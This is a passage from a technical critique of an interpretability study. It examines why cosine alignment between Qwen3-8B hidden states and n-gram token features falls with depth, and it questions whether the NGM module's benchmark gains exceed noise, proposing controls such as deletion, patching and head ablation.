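Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found that different subspaces within one layer of GPT-2 Small held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They rotated the residual stream and divided it into perpendicular subspaces, choosing the rotation so that each hidden state had other hidden states close to it in every subspace, which tends to make the subspaces independent. For an "a" that followed "under" in a text about licences, the most similar states in one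 subspace were also at "a", while the most similar states in another also came after "under".

To test the division, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from a text with a different previous token, and measured the change in the model's answer. The concentration of the effect was 0.89 on a scale from 0 (all subspaces have the same effect) to 1 (a single subspace has all of it). A random division into subspaces of the same sizes scored 0.36. The method always produces perpendicular subspaces, but it doesn't force information about the previous token into just one of them.

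GPT-2 Small is much smaller than Qwen3-8B and handles position differently, so the exact division may not carry over. But the current token always contributes to the hidden state along its own embedding, whereas the previous token contributes along its embedding only if an attention head's matrices happen to preserve that direction. The current token is therefore more likely to be the source of most of the gap in Qwen3-8B. A moderate value of $b$ is still possible, and the same-token control would detect it.

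### Three reasons for the lower score at layer 15

Between layers 2 and 15, the alignment falls from 0.312 to 0.137, a factor of 2.28. The cosine is the hidden state's component along the feature, divided by the state's length. It can therefore fall because the state gets longer or the component gets smaller. The component can shrink because the layers remove the information about the token or move it into other directions.

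The table shows how each change alone could produce the reported fall, assuming that the embeddings are perpendicular and each state contains only its current token.

| | Length of state | Part along $e_t$ | Token information in other directions | Two-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 10 | 4.41 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Layer 15, growth only | 22.8 | 4.41 | 0 | 0.137 |
| Layer 15, removal only | 10 | 1.94 | 0 | 0.137 |
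| Layer 15, change of direction only | 10 | 1.94 | 3.96 | 0.137 |

In the removal case, other information fills the rest of the state and keeps its length at 10. The change of direction is a partial rotation, as in the earlier four-dimensional example.

### Growth of the hidden states

Hidden states usually get longer as layers add updates. Adding an update $u$ changes the squared length of $h$ to

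$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

The last term is always positive, so the state gets shorter only if the update points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias towards growth that comes from addition alone.

If all updates have length one and are independent, their squared lengths add up on average, so $L$ updates have a combined length of about $\sqrt{L}$, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives. We can use this to see how much the score would fall without any removal. Give the token embedding a length of 0.286, and let every layer add a perpendicular update of length one. The two-token score after $l$ layers is then

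$$\frac{0.286}{\sqrt{2\,(0.286^2 + l)}}$$

This gives 0.140 at layer 2, because we chose the embedding length to match the gap there. At layer 15 it gives 0.052, compared with a reported gap of 0.053. We have to compare it with the gap because perpendicular embeddings give a shuffled score of zero. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since real updates vary in length and are not independent. But the result shows that the gap can shrink this much in a model that never removes a token's embedding or copies a neighbour's.

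Early measurements showed faster growth than $\sqrt{L}$. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reported that the norms of GPT2-XL's hidden states grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, a state's norm would grow by a factor of 1.77 over 13 layers, which would lower a score from 0.312 to 0.176. Growth would have to be about 6.5% per layer to explain the whole fall to 0.137.

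They suggest that lengthening the hidden state helps a model get rid of old information. Each layer reads a normalized copy of the state, so it has no direct access to the state's length. To cancel an old vector, the layer would have to write its negative at the right length, which is difficult. Writing slightly longer new vectors is easier and makes the old ones matter less. The attention matrices in GPT2-XL grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights. In some other models, though, the hidden states got shorter over part of the network.

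*LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes a different hypothesis, that changes in length and direction together encode each layer's position in the network. For the alignment test, the size of the growth in the model being tested is what matters.

The closest measurement is in *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026). Over the layers analysed, hidden states grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in GPT-2 Small and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. If the growth in Qwen3-8B-Base were spread evenly over all 36 layers, growth over 13 layers would lower the score to about 0.18. If it all happened between layers 2 and 15, the score would fall to 0.071. In that case, the layers would have had to nearly double the part of the hidden state along the feature to bring the score back up to 0.137.

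We can't fill in the missing value from another model, because growth differs so much between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured hidden states at five layers and found growth factors of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

The growth between the two reported layers, 2 and 15, would be easy to measure directly, but the measurement should exclude the first position. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the massive activations at the first token of Qwen3-8B appear at layer 7. If 99 ordinary states in a text grew from a length of 10 to 20 while the first grew from 10 to 5,000, the average length would rise about sevenfold, even though almost every state only doubled. Heimersheim and Turner excluded the first position from their averages because its growth was so different.

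Uniform growth also can't fully explain the reported scores. If every state became longer by the same factor in directions unrelated to the embeddings, the shuffled score and the gap would both shrink by that factor, but the shuffled score fell by a factor of 2.05 and the gap by 2.64. Either the layers added more of the direction that hidden states and features share, or they removed some of the position-dependent part. Sampling error could also account for part of the difference, since the number of texts is unknown.

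### Removal and change of direction

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for removal by computing the cosine between each layer's update and the state it was added to. They read a negative value as erasing existing content, a positive value as strengthening it, and a value near zero as writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, tested on ten maths problems, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, which they attribute to information arriving from neighbouring tokens. It was mostly positive over the next few layers. The rest of the first half tended to erase, and around the middle the model switched to strengthening. The other Llama models and the Qwen3 models they tested showed a similar pattern.

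Layer 15 of 36 is in the first half of Qwen3-8B, so the fall in alignment spans layers that probably erase a good deal. But an update can oppose the state as a whole without removing the current token. Suppose a state has 3 units along $e_t$ and 4 units along an orthogonal direction, and an update subtracts 2 units from the orthogonal part. The update has a cosine of −0.8 with the state, which looks like strong erasing. Yet the part along $e_t$ is unchanged, and the cosine between $e_t$ and the state rises from 0.60 to 0.83. Csordás and colleagues add that the measure misses new information when an update both erases and writes.

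A more direct measurement follows each update's contribution along the token's own embedding. Let $\hat e_t$ be the embedding divided by its length, and $u_t^k$ the combined update from layer $k$. Since the hidden state is a running sum,

$$h_t^l\cdot\hat e_t = \|e_t\| + \sum_{k=1}^{l} u_t^k\cdot\hat e_t$$

Negative terms show which layers reduce the state's component along $e_t$, and the length of the state doesn't affect them. If the sum stays constant from layer 2 to layer 15 while the cosine falls, the cosine is falling because the state is getting longer. If the sum shrinks, the information may be gone or may have moved. Models can remove specific information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes evidence that several attention heads in a small model removed what a head in the first layer had written.

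A change in the state's overall direction is harder to interpret. Shin and colleagues compared a token's normalized hidden states at different layers of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The cosine was high for adjacent layers and low for distant ones. Growth alone produces the same pattern, because if all the later updates are perpendicular to the state at layer 2, then

$$\cos(h_t^2, h_t^{15}) = \frac{\|h_t^2\|}{\|h_t^{15}\|}$$

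where the superscripts are layer numbers. For the lengths of 10 and 22.8 in the table, the cosine would be 0.44. A measured value well below this would mean that the later layers had also worked against the earlier state. One should compute it from the raw hidden states, because the learned scale factors in the normalization differ between layers.

Layer 15 is probably too early for the state's turn into a prediction to be the main reason its direction changes. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, questions such as which month comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the hidden state at the starting month towards the average state for a different month changed the models' preferred answers mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the last token's state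 towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third. In a 36-layer model, the switch between the two would come at about layer 24.

Haim and McNamee computed the average states separately for each layer, so their method works even if the direction representing "May" differs between layers. The starting month therefore remains available well beyond the depth of layer 15, which is evidence against complete removal, at least for tokens the model still needs. This doesn't show whether the information is still aligned with the input embedding.

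Current tokens were also harder to recover from the middle layers with the linear probes discussed earlier, so the fall in cosine alignment may not be due only to the layers moving token representations. One could test whether the layers move all tokens in the same way by fitting a map from hidden states to input embeddings on half the vocabulary and evaluating it on the other half. If the layers apply a common rotation, the map should also work on the unseen tokens.

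The offset curve would help show both why the signal fades with depth and whether it comes from the current token or its neighbours. If hidden states only get longer, all the scores that depend on position shrink by the same factor, and the curve has the same shape at layer 15 as at layer 2. If the layers remove the current token's embedding, the scores at offsets 0 and +1 fall faster than the score at −1. The previous token could then account for a larger share of a smaller signal.

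## Whether the model's predictions depend on what the cosine detects

Even if the cosine detected only neighbouring tokens, the model might make no use of them. The cosine describes a hidden state, while the prediction depends on how the later layers respond to it. Let $F(h)$ be the log probability that the rest of the model gives to the correct next token when the state is $h$. Removing a component of size $c$ along a unit vector $\hat u$ changes this by about

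$$-c\,\nabla F\cdot\hat u$$

The cosine determines $c/\|h\|$ but does not measure the gradient $\nabla F$. Suppose a state of length 10 has a component of 3 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and $F$ rises by 0.1 per unit of the first and by 5 per unit of the second. The first direction has the larger cosine, 0.30 compared with 0.02, but removing its component lowers $F$ by 0.3, while removing the second component lowers it by 1.

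Both kinds of mismatch occur in real models. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's hidden states into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated state was closest to the correct target state for 45–50% of test questions, compared with 5% by chance. He then inserted translated states into the target model while it generated text, and checked whether the text matched the original question. For one pair, the text matched in 23.3% of trials, and it never matched when he inserted the state for a different question. For the other two pairs, the text never matched, although their translated states were closest to the correct target state about as often.

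A tiny cosine can also accompany a large effect. In Llama2-7B, the three attention heads that matter most for reassembling split words produce output that barely aligns with the whole word's embedding. Yet when Busigin and Pinter copied only that output from a successful run into a failed one, they closed 39% of the gap between the two.

### What the module adds to a hidden state

NGM is the one intervention built on the alignment test. In the current version, Qu and colleagues change the hidden state after layers 2 and 15 as follows:

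$$\tilde h_t^l = h_t^l + \lambda\sum_{n\in\{2,3\}}\max\left(0,\,\cos(h_t^l, g_{t,n})\right)g_{t,n}$$

The scale $\lambda$ is 0.1. For a single window and a positive cosine, the added vector is $\lambda\|g\|/\|h\|$ times the state's existing component along the feature. The module therefore amplifies that component by 10% if the feature and the state are equally long, and by less if the state is longer.

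Amplifying the feature's direction can add the previous token's embedding, $e_{t-1}$, to a state that contained none of it. Suppose a state consists only of $e_t$, with length one, and $e_{t-1}$ is perpendicular to it and equally long. The two-token feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the state, so the module adds 0.035 of each embedding. An improvement in the model's answers could therefore come from information that the state lacked, and wouldn't show that the model had already been using a neighbour component.

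The update may also be very small. If a state still contains its token's embedding at the original length, and everything else in it is perpendicular to the embeddings, then $\|g\|/\|h\|$ equals the cosine, and the update for one window is $\lambda\cos^2$ times the state's length. With the reported alignments, that is about 1% at layer 2 and 0.2% at layer 15. For comparison, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, rounds each coordinate by up to 0.4%. These figures are rough because real embeddings are not perpendicular, but the actual update lengths would be easy to record.

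### The reported gains

Qu and colleagues tested the module on six models and ten benchmarks. The table shows the averages, in percent, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Original average | With module | Average gain | Gain on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.46 | 31.88 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.40 | 51.12 | 1.72 | 6.56 |
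| Qwen3-4B | 61.40 | 62.91 | 1.51 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.23 | 67.21 | 0.98 | 4.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.08 | 24.54 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.19 | 42.51 | 1.32 | 3.37 |

The largest gain, 6.56 points on GPQA-Diamond, is about 13 of that benchmark's 198 questions. GPQA-Diamond accounts for 38% of the average gain for Qwen3-1.7B and 43% for Qwen3-8B. Over the other nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gains an average of 0.62 points.

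Scores on so few questions vary from run to run. Qu and colleagues ran the module three times on each benchmark and report the spread, but not for the original models. All six original GPQA scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. If they were averages of three varying runs, this would happen only about once in 729 cases, so they are probably from single runs. If the original Qwen3-1.7B varies as much as the modified one, which had a standard deviation of 1.82 points, the difference of 6.56 points between them has a standard error of about 2.1. On the same assumption, the standard error for Qwen3-8B would be 3.3, so its gain of 4.21 could easily be chance.

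Qu and colleagues can reply that their evidence is the overall pattern across benchmarks. They repeated the runs, used two model families and found a higher average for every model. Scores rose in 57 of the 60 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in one. Random variation would produce about as many falls as rises, so this is good evidence against the claim that the gains are noise. It would be weaker if they had chosen the settings by their scores on the same benchmarks, since that would favour the modified model in each comparison. In the first version of the paper, they used a different scale for some models, 0.15 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and described their layer choices as heuristic.

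A consistent gain could also have several causes. The module might help because it adds local patterns, because it strengthens the current token, or because these models do slightly better after almost any small change at those layers. Repeating the same intervention on more models can't show which explanation is correct.

### What changed between versions

The first version reported average gains of 0.5 to 1.2 points for five Qwen3 models, including a 14B model that the current version omits. It also included more detailed tests on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 71.35 over eight benchmarks without the module:

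| Variant of the module | Average | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of 2 and 3 (default) | 72.17 | +0.82 |
| Window of 2 | 70.84 | −0.51 |
| Window of 3 | 71.35 | 0.00 |
| Window of 4 | 71.02 | −0.33 |
| Windows of 2, 3 and 4 | 71.36 | +0.01 |
| Default without the ReLU | 70.38 | −0.97 |
| Default with one gate for both windows | 71.07 | −0.28 |
| Default with normalized tokens | 71.48 | +0.13 |

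Only the default variant is clearly better than the original model. The eight variants average 71.21, slightly below the original. If the module helped by giving the model its stored local patterns, we would expect two-token windows alone to help, and adding four-token windows to the default shouldn't remove almost all of the gain. Qu and colleagues conclude that combining several window sizes matters. They may be right, but picking the highest of eight noisy averages as the default would also make it look better than similar variants.

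Removing the ReLU, the part of the gate that sets negative cosines to zero, lowered the average by 1.79 points, more than twice the default's gain. The resulting change to the hidden states seems too small to explain this drop. Removing the ReLU changes the update only where a cosine is negative, and the mean cosines are well above zero at both layers, so most negative values are probably small. They are also multiplied by 0.1. Qu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the ReLU blocks harmful updates. Unless negative cosines are common, a simpler explanation is that very small changes of any kind move the average by a point or two.

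The largest part of that drop came from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the score fell from 24.55 to 19.16. All the LiveCodeBench scores are multiples of 1/167, which suggests the test has 167 problems. If so, the variant without the ReLU solved nine fewer problems than the default, and the default solved four more than the original model.

The original models' scores also changed between versions because the evaluation settings differed. On GPQA-Diamond, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.83 in the first version and 26.77 in the current one, a difference of 12 questions, which is nearly as large as the module's best gain. The unmodified Qwen3-8B fell from 51.01 to 42.93, while its gain from the module rose from one question to about eight. Scores from different settings can't be compared directly, so these changes don't refute the later gains, but they make the size of any one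 gain uninformative.

The choice of benchmarks also favours the current version. In the first version, scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting and other explicit instructions, fell in four of five models. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 84.10 to 83.55. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in that version that a fixed injection rule doesn't suit all tasks equally well. IFEval showed this best, but the ten benchmarks averaged in the later version don't include it.

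### The missing injection controls

Qu and colleagues did not inject shuffled features, random vectors or the current token alone in either version of the paper. The closest control uses normalized tokens, which still give the model almost the same words. In the current version's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, every variant of the module beat the original model on GPQA-Diamond. One would expect this if the exact content of the injection mattered little for this benchmark, or if the original model's single run had scored low by chance.

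Four additional injections would separate the explanations:

- features from other positions in the same text, to test whether the match with the position matters
- random vectors, to test whether any small change would help
- the current token's embedding, to test whether the neighbours add anything
- the correct features with a constant weight, to test whether the cosine is a useful gate

Each replacement update should have the same length as the real update. Swapping in shuffled features alone would also shrink the gate. At layer 2, a feature from the wrong position has a lower cosine on average, so its injection would be only a little over half as strong. Worse results could then reflect the weaker injection, and better results could mean that the default injection was too strong.

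Experiments with Engram, the trained memory that inspired NGM, show that the choice of control can change the conclusion. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram tables to a model that generates images as sequences of tokens, then looked up memories in the trained model using tokens from other images. Tokens from an image of the same class changed the model's predictions by almost the same amount as tokens from an image of a different class, with divergences of 0.215 and 0.216. Replacing the table with random noise raised the divergence to 4.03. The class the memories came from hardly affected the predictions, although a comparison with noise alone would have suggested that the model retrieves specific memories.

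They also trained a model from scratch with a table of fixed random noise. Its image quality was nearly as good as with a learned table, with an FID of 2.53 instead of 2.43 (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better), so most of the module's contribution didn't depend on stored content. This result doesn't transfer directly to NGM, because their model could adapt to the noise during training and a frozen Qwen3 can't. Another of their tests would be easy to apply to NGM. They replaced the learned gate with a constant of 0.10, which improved FID from 4.89 to 4.49 on a smaller sample, so the memory's usefulness didn't depend on the gate's choices.

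Individual examples can't replace such controls. Qu and colleagues show three school maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved only with the module. Without it, the model got one wrong by computing 4 × 12 as 28. In the first version, the module raised the number of correct answers on GSM8K, the source of these problems, by nine out of 1,319. This is a net gain, so the module may have corrected many answers while introducing nearly as many new mistakes.

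Almost any intervention changes some answers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction from a model's hidden states changed the text of 42 of 50 responses but only reduced cases of the unwanted behaviour under study from 21 to 19. Removing the direction associated with that behaviour reduced them to 9. The NGM results lack this comparison.

The control also has to destroy the property being tested. *CausalDetox* (2026) steers a model away from toxic text by adding the average difference between the hidden states of paired non-toxic and toxic examples. At the same steering strength, shuffling the pairs reportedly removed the effect, with toxicity at 0.248 compared with 0.250 without steering. But however the examples are paired, the average difference equals the non-toxic average minus the toxic average. Shuffling the pairs within a fixed set of examples, as in the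 printed formula, can't change this value, so the actual control must have changed something else.

### Deleting the neighbour's component

Deleting the direction of the n-gram feature would also remove part of the current token, so a deletion test should start with the part of the previous token's embedding that is perpendicular to the current one:

$$u_t = e_{t-1} - (e_{t-1}\cdot\hat e_t)\,\hat e_t$$

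*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a suitable deletion formula, which it applies to a direction that separates languages:

$$h_t' = h_t - \left((h_t-\mu)\cdot\hat u_t\right)\hat u_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the layer's average hidden state and $\hat u_t$ is $u_t$ divided by its length. Subtracting $\mu$ first sets the component to its average value instead of zero, which matters when all the states share a direction. The outcome is the change in the log probability of the actual next token. Deleting the component only at layer 2 might not be enough, because later attention heads could copy it back in, so one should also try deleting it at every later layer.

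The vector $w$ must have length one. Yang and colleagues, who removed recovered words in a similar way, write the removed part as $(h\cdot w)\,w$. If $w$ had length 2, subtracting this would remove four times the component of $h$ along $w$, leaving a component three times as large as the original with the opposite sign.

It is also easy to choose a control that changes the state too little. Suppose a state in Qwen3-8B has length 10 and a component of 1.4 along $\hat u_t$. Its component along a random direction is typically only 0.16, so deleting a random direction removes about a ninth as much. A fair control subtracts a random vector of length 1.4. A stricter one uses the embedding of a token from elsewhere in the text, since the model may respond differently to changes along a direction that embeddings share.

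*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) deletes token directions in Minerva-7B, using 25 questions that the model answered incorrectly even though other tests suggested it held the right answer. Removing the direction of the wrong answer corrected 11 responses and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The random vector had the same length as the target, but a direction's length doesn't affect how much a projection removes, so the random deletion probably removed much less. The 11 corrections are still evidence that token directions can affect answers, although these directions are for words the model is about to produce, not for neighbours it has read.

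Switching off a memory may change a model's predictions only slightly, even if the model has learned to use it. In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) switched off one layer of a trained n-gram memory while the model chose between two meanings of a word. Across 270 word families, the correct answer's lead was 0.0164 logits larger with that layer on (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0315). If the two answers were otherwise equally likely, this would raise the probability of the correct one from 50% to 50.4%. A deletion test on NGM's features should therefore measure probabilities over a lot of text, because accuracy on a few hundred questions would miss an effect this small.

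If deletion lowers the log probability much more than the controls do, the model uses the neighbour's component that the cosine measures. If it doesn't, the model may still use information about the neighbour that attention has written in other directions. Checking this would require repeating the deletion with directions from a linear probe.

### Swapping neighbours between texts

Activation patching replaces part of one run's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. The resulting state is closer to what the model normally produces than if that part were deleted. For the alignment test, one could use two texts with the same current token but different predecessors, such as "Eiff, el" and "chap, el", and swap only the components along the two predecessors. If the model uses these components, "Tower" should become less likely after "Eiff, el".

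Replacing the whole hidden state would be less informative. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that a whole-state replacement can show where a model carries important information but not which feature within the state matters. The replacement would also swap everything else the state encodes about the two texts.

Busigin and Pinter's experiments are the best existing test of whether models use information about a neighbour. Busigin and Pinter swapped attention outputs between split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The swap closed 50.8% of the gap on a measure that also works for ordinary phrases, compared with 6.2% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". When the split words shared their first piece instead, so that attention had almost the same information to bring in, the swap closed 1% of the gap on their main measure.

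The early layers therefore use the previous token, and much more for word pieces than for ordinary word pairs. The experiment measured how similar a late hidden state was to the state for the whole word, but this similarity correlates with the model's predictions. Among the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the most likely next token matched that for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

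These experiments swap the complete attention output, so they don't separately test the part that points along the neighbour's input embedding. The effect could come entirely from directions that the cosine can't detect. The difference between word pieces and ordinary phrases is still useful for designing a test of Qwen3-8B, because averaging over all tokens could hide a strong effect at the ends of split words and names.

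### Disabling heads and parameters

One could also disable the heads that bring in the previous token. This requires zeroing each head's output before the attention layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common method zeroes a slice of the layer's output after that matrix, which doesn't disable the head.

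Huang also recommends choosing the heads on one part of the data and testing them on another, with a measure that is not near its minimum or maximum. In a model with 144 heads, disabling the five most important ones had a larger effect on new data than disabling any of 1,000 matched random selections. For Qwen3-8B, one could select heads that attend to the previous token and write along that token's embedding, then compare them with random heads from the same layers. But disabling a head removes everything it writes, so a large effect would not show that the part along the embedding caused it.

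*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) found that models depend heavily on the current token. The study searched for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. With only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings, Pythia 1B's difficulty in predicting each token had a correlation of 0.959 with that of a simple table of token pairs. Removing these weights from the full model made it repeat one frequent token, but removing a random set of the same size and distribution across the layers had almost no effect.

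These weights are most concentrated in the first layer's MLP, so the model may do much of this work before layer 2. In GPT-2 large, the first layer already turns hidden states away from the input embeddings and towards the states that produce the next-token prediction. The current token's embedding could therefore remain in the residual stream, and keep the cosine high, past the layers that use it most.

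Copying is a more sensitive test of whether predictions depend on neighbouring tokens than most benchmarks are. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. Models with the token-copying heads disabled could no longer repeat nonsense, but they could still translate words and find synonyms. When asked to copy a sentence, they paraphrased it. A benchmark that accepts any wording could therefore fail to detect the loss of exact lexical information.

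An induction head continues a repeated sequence of random tokens by finding the position just after the current token's earlier occurrence. In the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues described, it does this using information about which token came before each position. One could give Qwen3-8B random sequences that repeat once, remove the component along the previous token's embedding from each hidden state, and measure the probability of the correct tokens in the second half. If that probability falls much further than it does after subtracting random vectors of the same length, copying depends on the component that the cosine detects. If copying survives the removal but fails when the heads that attend to the previous token are disabled, the model gets its information about the previous token from directions that the cosine misses.
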